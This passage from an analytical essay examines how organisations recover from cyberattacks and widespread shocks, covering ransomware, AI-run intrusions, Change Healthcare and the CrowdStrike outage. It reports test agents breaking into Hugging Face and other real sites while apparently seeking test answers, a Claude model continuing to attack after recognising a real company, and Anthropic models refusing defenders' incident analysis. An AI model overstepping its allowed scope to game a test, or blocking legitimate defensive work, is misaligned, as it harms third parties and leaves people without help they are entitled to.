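Cash can also help a firm keep its staff. DesJardine and Bansal's *Bouncing Back* cites a 2006 study of US airlines after the attacks of 11 September, which found that airlines with fewer layoffs recovered faster. The airlines that avoided layoffs generally started with more money and less debt. With so few airlines to compare, researchers can't separate the effect of keeping staff from the effect of the money itself.

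There is more research on whether firms recover faster if they treat employees, communities and the environment well. In *Bouncing Back*, DesJardine, Bansal and Yang (2017) measured the severity of 963 US firms' losses in the 2008 financial crisis and the time each firm took to recover. They found that strategic social and environmental practices, which involve long-term commitments, contributed more to resilience than tactical ones, which are easier to start and stop.

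The earlier draft by DesJardine and Bansal used a different sample, 502 large US and Canadian firms. It counted a firm as recovered once the firm's weekly average share price reached its closing price on 16 September 2008. Recovery took 67 weeks on average, and about 12 weeks less for firms that were on a well-known index of sustainable companies from 2005 to 2007. Those firms also had smaller initial losses, but that result was significant only at the 10% level.

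This measure of recovery compares a firm's share price with its old price rather than with what it would have been without the shock, and it counts a firm as recovered even if its price dropped again a week later. The main estimate also left out 107 firms whose shares had not recovered by January 2012. As a check, DesJardine and Bansal gave those firms the maximum recovery time of 171 weeks, and the results held.

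The study also shows only a correlation. DesJardine and Bansal controlled for size, debt, profitability, short-term finances and industry, but another factor, such as better managers, may explain both why a firm looks after its employees and why it survives a crisis.

Other studies of the same crisis have conflicting results. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* found that US firms with strong records of social responsibility had share returns four to seven percentage points higher during the crisis, and could borrow more. There was no such gap before or after the crisis, which suggests that trust helps most when lenders and customers are nervous. But the University of Guelph's *Sustainable Practices Good for Business During Economic Crises* (2022) reports research finding that similar practices helped firms during the Covid-19 pandemic but hurt them in the 2007–08 crisis.

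Results from the pandemic may also depend on which industries gained from it. *Corporate Innovation and Resilience in the United States* (Shakhmuradyan and Campagnolo, 2025) used accounts and weekly share prices for over 900 listed firms. Share prices of firms that had reported research spending before the pandemic rose by 10% on average in its aftermath. Those firms were also less likely to make a loss from the crisis and recovered faster. Research spending is highest in industries such as software and medicine, where demand often grew during the pandemic, so such spending might not help as much after a cyberattack.

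### Better defences afterwards

A firm that has recovered is still in danger if the attackers can come back. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) studied whether victims improve their defences. They compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation used in 2018 and 2022.

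The researchers counted how many of five basic security functions each organisation's products covered: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. They also counted product categories, including four they considered most important, such as firewalls and control of user accounts.

| Average number covered | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra increase after an attack |
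|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Most important categories (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

All three extra increases are statistically significant. The attacked organisations did not increase their total number of products significantly more than the others did, so the clearest change was in the range of their defences. They also moved towards larger suppliers and suppliers that sell several kinds of product.

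The study used difference-in-differences and the two groups were very similar in 2018, so the attacks probably caused much of the extra increase. But with only one year of data from before the attacks, Hajizada and colleagues could not check whether the groups were already diverging. They also included only organisations with data for both 2018 and 2022, so the study leaves out victims that closed in between.

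The study counts products and does not measure recovery either. An organisation can own backup software without ever testing a backup. Even in 2022, the average victim's products covered fewer than half of the five functions. Hajizada and colleagues cite earlier research that found firms are less likely to suffer a data breach if they adopt security products beforehand, so the extra products may well make a second attack less likely.

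They may also displace new projects. Another study that Hajizada and colleagues cite found that firms spent more intensively on IT after a data breach but started fewer new IT projects. If the projects they didn't start would have been profitable, a firm could end up better protected but still worse off than it would have been without the breach.

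## What AI changes about an attack

AI agents have cut some attacks from weeks to hours, but have changed victims' repair work much less. How much the extra speed matters depends on which part of an incident gets shorter.

### Four stages of an incident

An incident begins with the intrusion, in which the attacker gets in, explores and does the harm. Detection is when the victim notices. After the outage, customers may or may not return. The stages can overlap, because staff may notice the intruder during the intrusion or only when their computers stop working.

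| Stage | Who sets the pace | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The attacker | Hours instead of weeks in some cases |
| Detection | The victim's staff and monitoring software | Less time to notice, but better tools for noticing |
| Outage | The victim's repair team, backups and suppliers | Faster investigation in at least one case |
| Return of customers | Customers and rivals | Nothing directly |

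A faster attack does not by itself mean a longer recovery. Suppose intruders spend two weeks inside a firm's network before locking its files, and repairs take six weeks. If AI agents do the same work in ten hours, the outage still lasts six weeks, and a firm with sales of 100 a year still loses about 11.5. The firm was working normally until its files were locked, so shortening the intrusion does not change the sales it loses.

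Asahi would probably still have had to take orders by hand for nine weeks even if its intruders had finished in an afternoon instead of ten days.

### How many attacks AI runs

The most complete public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online dataset of attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of it. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it from published reports and graded each case by the strength of the evidence and by how much of the attack the AI ran.

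| Year | Attacks listed | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own and 67 "semi-autonomously", and it helped a person with the other 197. Some of the semi-autonomous cases probably needed too much human direction to count as AI-run attacks. Many of the older cases are frauds that used faked voices or videos, which can cost a company a lot of money but don't stop its work.

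These figures are a poor guide to how common AI-run attacks are, because the dataset includes only attacks that somebody wrote about, and an AI-run attack makes a better story than an ordinary one. Suppose one in ten AI-run attacks gets written up, but only one in fifty attacks in which AI just helps. The 79 published AI-run cases in 2026 would then represent 790 attacks and the other 98 cases would represent 4,900, so the true share of AI-run attacks would be 14%, not 45%. The dataset could also undercount AI-run attacks, because AI companies can see misuse of their own services but not of models that attackers run on their own computers.

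The evidence for individual cases varies too. The dataset classes 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have sources from two or more independent publishers. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, admits missing some attacks and getting others wrong. Researchers are also looking harder for AI than they did in 2024. Still, a rise from none to 79 in two years is too large to dismiss as a change in reporting, particularly since AI models became much better at this work over the same period.

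### Hours instead of weeks

The clearest example of the extra speed is a ransomware intrusion described in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* by Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intrusion took less than ten hours and would normally have taken people around two weeks. That is about 34 times faster if the people would have worked day and night, or eight times faster if two weeks means ten eight-hour days. A person still set the objectives and made the important decisions.

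Unit 42 learned about the use of AI partly from the attacker during negotiations, but it also found traces of AI tools that support the claim. Unit 42 estimated the two weeks itself, and it sells protection against such attacks. It does not report how long the victim's outage lasted, so the case is evidence about speed but not recovery.

Other attackers have gained much less. Russian-speaking hackers used an AI coding tool in attacks on seven companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. An investigator who studied the logs thought the AI made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. At 50% faster, two weeks of work still takes more than nine days. The hackers belonged to a ransomware group called Aur0ra, and Claims Journal reports that at least one victim, a Louisiana title insurer, appeared on the group's leak site,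 which usually means the victim did not pay.

Microsoft described an attack on an unnamed internet provider in which the intruder compromised three servers within 13 minutes. The intruder was searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft linked the attack to an AI hacking platform but could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work, so the AI may not have run the attack.

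In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026), David Kennedy, a security expert who used to work for the US National Security Agency, describes more than 30 AI agents stealing a company's data and encrypting its file system in 14 minutes. Kennedy says about four and a half hours passed before anyone noticed. Nobody has independently confirmed the incident, so it is weaker evidence than the cases that Unit 42 and Microsoft investigated.

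The three times are not directly comparable. Thirteen minutes covers three servers, 14 minutes covers a company's whole file system, and ten hours covers an intrusion through several layers of defences. These accounts all describe the attack in much more detail than the victim's recovery.

### What Hugging Face lost

More is known about the recovery of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent using several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody had ordered the attack. The agent was apparently looking for the answers to the test.

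*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent carried them out over about four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. It spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

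Despite all that activity, Hugging Face lost very little. The agent read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, along with some internal data and records of searches. It also obtained credentials (passwords and digital keys that give access to a system). The company found no changes to its customers' models or datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no date for the return to normal work and describes no general outage. By 16 July, three days after the agent's last action, the company had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials, and was still replacing others as a precaution. It had already cancelled some stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to do so on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). So the urgent repairs took about a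 week at most. The amount of staff time and business lost is unknown.

This was a good outcome, but Hugging Face's defences were not the main reason for it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer as saying that the agent only simulated the results of the destructive commands it issued to the company's cloud services. The agent also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). A criminal with the same access could have done far more damage in those four and a half days.

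Hugging Face was one of several accidental victims. OpenAI said its models had also broken into accounts on four other services, though it had found nothing else as severe. Researchers later traced its agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). In a separate test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to the AI Incident Database. The model continued attacking after recognising that the company was probably real.

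### A ransom that could not buy back the data

An AI-run attack on another company shows how lasting damage could happen. The security company Sysdig calls the attack JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), by Sysdig's director of threat research, describes an agent that encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's database server. The agent deleted the originals and their history, then deleted whole databases, and left a note demanding Bitcoin.

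Paying could not have restored the records, because the agent had displayed the decryption key once and never saved or sent it. JADEPUFFER was therefore a wiper in effect, even though it demanded a ransom. According to a comment in the agent's code, it had first copied the databases elsewhere, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy. The payment address may have been a mistake, since it appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, though it is also a working account.

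The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reports that a person set up the attack, but the AI agent then carried out more than 600 actions without anyone at the keyboard. At one point, it went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

A careless person could also have failed to save the key, so speed alone did not cause its loss. But ransomware gangs have a reason to keep their keys, because victims will stop paying if nobody ever gets their data back. A person carrying out the attack over several days would have had time to notice that the key was missing. The agent worked so fast that the operator had little chance to catch the mistake before the agent deleted the originals.

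How long the damage lasts depends on whether the victim had backups, and Clark does not say whether it did. Without them, staff can rewrite configuration records, though this may take weeks, but they may be unable to re-create deleted customer data. The evidence comes from one company with products to sell. Brandefense (2026), another security firm, cautions that no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed the case.

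Sysdig reported in July that the operator had returned with a new tool for encrypting trained AI models. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the tool keeps a protected copy of the key, so payment could in principle restore the files. The operator had evidently fixed the earlier mistake, which suggests that lost keys may not remain a problem in AI-run attacks.

A company with an offline copy of a specialised model can restore it like any other files, losing only the training done since the copy was made. Without a copy, the company would have to rebuild the model. Clark estimates that this would cost $75,000 to $500,000, and that the company would first have to reconstruct the training data if it was on the same machine as the model.

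Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the agent re-entered the machine it had used in the first campaign. That machine was probably a decoy, because Sysdig had apparently planted text there for intruders to read. So the second campaign is good evidence that the attacker was persistent, but not that a real company was harmed twice.

### Finishing before anyone can isolate the systems

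Speed can lead to lasting harm if the attacker finishes before the victim disconnects its machines. Let A be the time the attacker needs to damage everything, and D the time until the victim isolates its systems. If the damage builds up evenly, the share of systems damaged is

F = D / A, up to a maximum of 1

| Time the attacker needs | Isolated after 1 hour | Isolated after 24 hours | Isolated after 10 days |
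|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.3% | 7% | 71% |
| Ten hours | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A firm that isolates its systems within a day loses 7% of them to the two-week attacker and all of them to the ten-hour attacker. That could easily be the difference between a bad week and a six-week outage. But once an attack finishes before the victim responds, extra speed does no further damage, so a firm that takes 24 hours loses all its systems whether the attack lasts ten hours or 14 minutes. Knight Capital's trading losses, by contrast, had no such limit and would have kept growing by the minute.

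Ransomware attackers often lock files only at the end of an attack, so a victim that notices them before then may lose nothing. This makes the gap between catching and missing an intruder even larger than the table shows.

Speed therefore does the most harm to organisations whose monitoring would have caught a slower attacker, and matters less to those that would have missed the attacker anyway. Asahi's staff did not discover the intruders during their ten days in the network, so moving faster would have helped the intruders little.

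Hugging Face's security software produced alerts during the attack, but noze reports that nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority. The company took days to detect the attack, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. About two-thirds of the agent's actions took place over a weekend, when fewer people were likely to be watching. Human attackers also choose quiet hours, but an agent can work through them without a break.

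AI agents can also be easier to notice than human attackers. Most of the agent's actions at Hugging Face failed, and failed attempts leave records. An attacker that makes thousands of attempts in a weekend gives a good alarm system more chances to detect it, though someone still has to respond to the alarm.

### Reaching the backups

The most damaging thing an attacker can do with extra time is find and delete the backups. An intruder destroyed most of Code Spaces' data and backups in 12 hours without AI. Agents that can explore several parts of a network at once might do the same more often, before staff realise they need to protect the remaining copies. JADEPUFFER's agent deleted both the configuration records and their stored history, which removed one easy way to restore them.

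But an attacker cannot reach an offline copy, however fast the attack, so a firm that has one faces the same repair job after a 14-minute attack as after a two-week one.

Fast attacks can make backups more useful. After a six-week intrusion, the last backup that is certainly free of back doors may be six weeks old. If the whole attack took ten hours, last night's backup may be clean, and the firm loses a day of records instead of six weeks' worth. The firm can rely on that backup only if it can reliably tell from its logs when the intruder arrived.

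### More victims for each attacker

AI agents also let one person attack far more organisations. Over a few weeks from 25 September 2026, a single hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The AI cost about $5,000, or about $50 for each company breached.

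Less skilled attackers can do this too. It-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex* reports that another hacker used AI agents to make up for a lack of technical knowledge. An attack on the coding platform OpenCode in October affected 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

Most attempts still fail. The hacker with 1,200 targets got into about 8% of them. A 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic says it succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in that campaign, according to OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) finds that AI lets hackers operate at a larger scale, but that they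 still depend on their targets having old systems and weak security.

Breaching a website is also very different from stopping a factory. Deere and Cummins are large enough to absorb a serious outage, and a break-in that leaves production running would do them less harm. The greater danger is to smaller organisations that were not previously worth an attacker's time. An attacker who needs two weeks for each victim can attack at most 26 a year, and will prefer those that can pay a large ransom. If a break-in costs $50, a firm with 20 staff becomes worth attacking.

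Suppose a criminal group used to attack 20 large companies a year, all of which survived. With AI agents, it also attacks 200 small firms a year, and 2% of them (an illustrative figure) close. The group now causes four closures a year, even though its attacks are no more damaging than before. The number of organisations that never recover can therefore rise while harm to the average victim stays the same or even falls.

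Attackers with many victims may also take less care over each one. Sending a working decryption program to a firm that has paid takes time, and an operator with 200 victims may not bother. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening.

### AI in detection and repair

Defenders also use AI, and Hugging Face is the best-documented case. Its monitoring system used a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, which eventually revealed the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

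The analysis probably made the repairs safer as well as quicker, because an attacker can use any stolen password that staff miss to get back in. According to noze, the attacking agent had disguised its traffic, so a simple search of the logs would have found only a quarter of the exposed secrets.

Anthropic's models also refused to do much of the defenders' analysis, because their safety rules did not distinguish between studying an attack and carrying one out. The attacker did not have this problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) predicts that defenders will need time to find and build the right tools.

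Faster analysis shortens only one part of an outage. If a task takes T days and AI makes a fraction p of it s times faster, the new time is

T′ = T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a six-week outage consists of five days of investigation and 37 days of rebuilding machines, restoring data and testing. If AI makes the investigation ten times faster, the outage falls from 42 days to 37.5, and the firm with sales of 100 loses 10.3 instead of 11.5. Even an instant investigation would leave an outage of 37 days, so a firm with four weeks of cash would still run out of money.

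AI might speed up the other 37 days too, for example by rewriting lost configurations or testing restored systems. Evidence for this is scarce, and AI can't remove some delays, such as the days it takes to copy large backups or the wait for suppliers to deliver new machines.

Attackers can use AI to make repairs slower. Unit 42 found that the agents in its ransomware case had set up several overlapping ways back into the network. If staff miss one, the attacker can return through it, so staff may have to rebuild machines they would otherwise have kept. This could lengthen the outage even though the attack was short.

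Automatic isolation would help more than faster analysis against an attack that lasts minutes. Unit 42 recommends software that cancels credentials and cuts off affected systems without waiting for a person. The drawback is false alarms, but if they stopped all of a firm's work for half a day twice a year, the firm would lose only about 0.27% of its annual sales. A six-week outage costs 11.5%, so the software would make up for its false alarms if it prevented one such outage every 42 years.

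So far, the benefits have probably gone mainly to organisations that were already likely to recover. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computers and staff who know how to run large models. A small manufacturer such as ZEGO would have had to hire that expertise during the weeks its production was stopped.

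## When many organisations are hit at once

Most of the victims described so far got help from organisations that were still working. Sixty-two firms made brake valves after the Aisin fire, banks lent to companies after data breaches, and Merck borrowed vaccines from a government stockpile. In a common shock, which hits many organisations at the same time, victims compete for the same repair teams, loans and spare parts. Evidence from organisations that were hit alone may therefore make recovery look easier than it would be in a common shock.

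It can also overstate the risk of losing market share. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals for good, but if its rivals have stopped too, customers can't switch to them. Suppose five firms each have sales of 20 a year, and an attack stops all five for four weeks. When they reopen, each still has 20% of the market, but together they have lost about 7.7 in sales. A researcher who compared the firms with each other would find no effect.

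### The repair queue

Suppose malware disables 1,000 firms on the same day. Each firm needs a specialist team for three weeks, only 200 teams exist, and each firm can pay its bills for eight weeks without income. A firm attacked alone would reopen after three weeks, with five weeks of cash left. When all 1,000 are attacked together, the first 200 reopen after three weeks and the next 200 after six. The other 600, or 60% of the total, would have to wait nine to fifteen weeks to reopen, so they run out of cash first, although the malware did no more damage to them than to the others.

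With N victims, k teams, a repair time of s weeks and a cash runway of c weeks, the share of firms that run out of cash is

1 − (k/N) × (c/s, rounded down), but never less than 0

In the example, eight weeks is long enough for two full rounds of repairs, so the share is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can change the result a lot. The table counts a firm as surviving if it reopens just as its money runs out.

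| Change to the example | Firms that run out of cash |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A loan covers one more week of costs | 40% |
| Repairs take two weeks instead of three | 20% |
| There are 400 teams instead of 200 | 20% |
| Half the firms repair their own systems within eight weeks | 10% |
| Reduced trading covers half of each firm's weekly costs | 0% |

Reduced trading may matter most in practice, since few of the large victims in earlier sections stopped working completely. Emergency credit can also save many firms cheaply, because 200 of the 600 are only a week short of reopening.

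The order of repairs matters when some firms have more cash than others. Suppose half the firms have enough cash to last four weeks and half have enough for sixteen. If the teams start with the firms that have the least cash, 300 firms run out. That rises to 500 if the teams start with the richest firms, which they might do because those firms pay more.

The formula assumes that every firm joins the queue on the same day. The teams can repair about 67 firms a week, so if the attacker had spread the same 1,000 attacks evenly over fifteen weeks, no firm would have had to wait and all would have survived. An attacker whose AI agents can reach a thousand targets in a few days could therefore cause closures that a slower attacker would not, even without doing more damage to any one firm.

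### How losses reach customers and suppliers

An attack can also harm firms whose own computers are working. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured this for the 2017 NotPetya attack. They identified eight listed companies, including FedEx and the food company Mondelez, that the attack had disrupted and that together reported losses of $1.8 billion. They then compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies with similar firms in the same industry and country.

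Over 2017 and 2018, the customers' annual operating profit was lower by 1.3% of their assets, which is about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The loss was concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the disrupted company's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The researchers also found no significant loss among the eight companies' suppliers or their customers' customers.

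The paper's estimate of the customers' total loss, $7.3 billion or four times the direct loss, is doubtful. Its published averages produce that figure if the loss is 1.3% of the customers' operating profit, but the estimated fall was 1.3% of their assets, which is much more. Their combined assets were about $9 trillion, so the loss would be about $118 billion a year. That is not believable either, as it is over ten times the White House's estimate of $10 billion for the whole attack. The 1.3% estimate gives small and giant customers equal weight, so multiplying it by assets that belong mostly to the giants can badly overstate the total. Customers did lose money, but the study does not establish that they lost four times as much as the direct victims.

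The customers got through the disruption by using their cash and drawing on bank credit lines, at slightly higher interest rates. They did not cut jobs or investment, and were no more likely to fall behind on their loans. But the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend, which might not be true the next time many organisations are hit at once.

Crosignani and colleagues also found signs of a lasting loss for the eight companies. Within six months, their customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparison firms had. In 2018, the customers became more likely to drop the supplier that NotPetya had disrupted. The study counts relationships, not sales, so the companies may have lost only small accounts. Losses that small could easily fail to show up in the total sales of a company as large as Maersk or Merck.

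In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 major US natural disasters, each lasting less than 30 days. For every $1 of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. When a disaster hit one of a customer's suppliers, the customer's sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, even though the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of customers' costs on average. Customers lost sales mainly when the affected supplier made specialised products, which are hard to replace.

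Customers' sales growth was weakest about a year after the disaster and was back to normal within two years. But sales needed a period of unusually high growth to return to their old path, and there was none. Adding up the quarterly estimates puts sales roughly 3% below their expected level after two years, with a wide margin of error. Investors seem to have expected a smaller loss, since the customers' shares fell by only about 1%.

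Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records of about 750,000 Japanese firms to follow the effects of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower at firms with a customer there. One step further along the supply chain, growth was 2.8 points lower at customers' customers and 2.1 points lower at suppliers' suppliers. The study of NotPetya detected no losses that far along the chain, perhaps because it began with eight companies, while the disaster area contained more than 20,000.

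Firms inside the disaster area grew only 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, a smaller gap than for firms that merely bought from the area. This is probably because many of the firms elsewhere had also lost suppliers or customers, which makes the direct damage look too small. The study also leaves out firms that closed, because it includes only firms with sales figures for all three years.

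The four prefectures worst affected by the 2011 earthquake produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without trade between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so supply links more than doubled the loss. Japan's industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011. After a year it was growing at its earlier rate again, but production in the four prefectures was still about 3.5% below its level before the earthquake.

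### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, a ransomware attack on one company cut off income to thousands of others. Change Healthcare is the largest US clearinghouse for medical claims. It passes bills from hospitals and doctors to insurers and helps the payments flow back. It handles about 44% of the money in the US medical system, according to the Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury. The company discovered the attack on 21 February and took its systems offline. It had backups, but had not isolated them from the network, so the attack affected them too. More than a third of its clients had contracts that required them to use only Change Healthcare, which made it harder for them to switch.

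The attack came more than halfway through the quarter, yet hospitals' revenue for the whole quarter was about 17% below projections. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94% of hospitals reported a financial effect, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The damage was worst for small providers. Larger hospitals typically had four to ten months of cash, while 55% of doctors in another survey had used their own money to pay their practices' bills.

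Most of the missing income seems to have been delayed rather than lost. Hospitals that received emergency money from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had their Medicare revenue fall by an average of 66% over six weeks compared with a year earlier, according to research described in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* that this revenue then rose above the previous year's level in April and May as the backlog cleared. A delay can still ruin a clinic with four weeks of cash. The Office of Financial Research reports that a few providers closed or had to sell their businesses, and that at the end of June the smallest were still missing about 7% of their expected Medicare revenue for January to March.

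Emergency credit probably prevented more closures. By the end of April, UnitedHealth, the parent company of Change Healthcare, had lent providers $6.5 billion, and by mid-June Medicare had advanced more than $3.2 billion. Together, this equalled only about two and a half days' worth of the claims Change Healthcare normally processes. Most of the hospitals that received Medicare money got more than they had lost, while over 300 others with comparable or worse losses got nothing. McDill notes that the hospitals that got nothing were more often rural or outside a large group.

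Change Healthcare needed nine months to restore its systems fully, according to TechRadar's *UnitedHealth is now asking doctors to repay the loans it gave out*. UnitedHealth's loans to providers eventually reached $9.03 billion, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans* shows that about $3.2 billion was still outstanding in mid-2025, sixteen months after the attack. This is only weak evidence of lasting damage, because the loans were interest-free and borrowers had little reason to repay quickly.

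UnitedHealth put its own cost from the hack at $3.09 billion for 2024, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* in Becker's Hospital Review. Change Healthcare could lose business to other clearinghouses, which had stayed open, but hospitals could not lose patients to each other because nearly all of them had the same problem. In October 2024, Change Healthcare's clients were coming back, but not with all their business, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UnitedHealth Bumps Change Hack Cost Estimate to Nearly $2.9B* (2024).

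### The CrowdStrike outage

The fastest large shock to hit many organisations at once in recent years was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by then. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

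The update destroyed no data. To repair a computer, someone usually had to restart it in a special mode and delete one file. If that took 15 minutes per computer, repairing them all took about 2.1 million hours, or one working week for 53,000 people. A thousand specialists would have needed a year. But CrowdStrike said that about 99% of the Windows computers running its software were back online within ten days. Thousands of organisations used their own staff, and the same simple instructions worked for all of them. In some common shocks, once one victim has found the fix, the others can copy it.

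Even so, some outages lasted much longer than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which cost it roughly $500 million. Other US airlines that had received the same update recovered sooner. Delta's system for assigning crews had fallen so far behind that restarting the computers was not enough.

There is little sign of lasting harm. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months that followed. But the damage from a wiper that spread as widely would be far harder to repair. If staff had needed eight hours per computer to reinstall software and restore data, the job would have taken 1.7 million people a working week, and some of the data might have had no backup.

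### The case that losses are limited

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, argues that cyber catastrophes do limited economic damage because people can reverse their effects. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800 million in today's money. Together they cost about $350 billion after inflation, according to the slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), while natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. Four more recent cyber catastrophes, all within 16 months, cost only $5.7 billion together (Johansmeyer, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*).

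*How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) explains the difference by comparing two attacks on energy companies. Ransomware stopped the US fuel pipeline company Colonial for several days in 2021 but left the pipeline intact. A missile strike on the Syvash wind farm in Ukraine did physical damage, which no backup can undo. In the magazine War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer makes the same argument about natural disasters. Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of places in need of physical repair, and crews may have to clear debris before they can reach them.

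The CrowdStrike outage fits this argument well, and Change Healthcare fits it fairly well. The cost figures are less reliable. *Rewriting History* draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles listing the worst computer viruses, and ten of the 24 events have only one estimate or several identical ones. The most expensive years were 2000, 2001 and 2003, and Johansmeyer calls the estimates for those years debatable. If journalists and security companies exaggerated the early losses, the true total is even lower than $350 billion, but the decline since then is also smaller than it appears.

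The record is also too short to rule out a rare disaster. An event that happens once a century on average has about a three in four chance of not appearing in a 27-year record.

A firm may not recover even when its computers can be fully repaired. In the queue example, a team could repair any firm's systems in three weeks, but 600 firms still ran out of cash. Early estimates of an attack's cost are likely to miss closures that happen months later. The $350 billion also excludes attacks with a single victim, however large, because Johansmeyer is studying widespread events.

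### Scenarios of much larger losses

Johansmeyer describes two scenarios with far higher losses, both published by the insurance market Lloyd's of London. In the 2015 scenario, a cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States and costs from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In the 2023 scenario, an attack disrupts the global financial system and costs $3.5 trillion over five years. That is ten times the estimated combined cost of all cyber catastrophes since 1998, but less than 1% of the world's output over five years.

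In 2018 the International Monetary Fund published an estimate that cyberattacks could cost banks about $100 billion in an average year, and $270 billion to $350 billion if attacks became twice as frequent and spread more easily between banks. These figures are not directly comparable with Johansmeyer's, because they include losses that affect only one bank.

Accounting for probability removes part of the disagreement. The Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion is the cost if the attack happens, while Johansmeyer's 24 events cost an average of about $13 billion a year. If the Lloyd's attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $35 billion a year. If the chance were about 1 in 270, its expected cost would match the $13 billion. So someone could accept both sets of figures and still think that most of the expected loss comes from an attack that has never happened.

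The two sides also assume different kinds of damage. In the 2015 blackout scenario, malware destroys generators, and restoring software can't repair them. Johansmeyer's argument about reversibility therefore doesn't apply. It applies better to an attack on payments, provided that banks have clean records and enough staff to all restore them at once.

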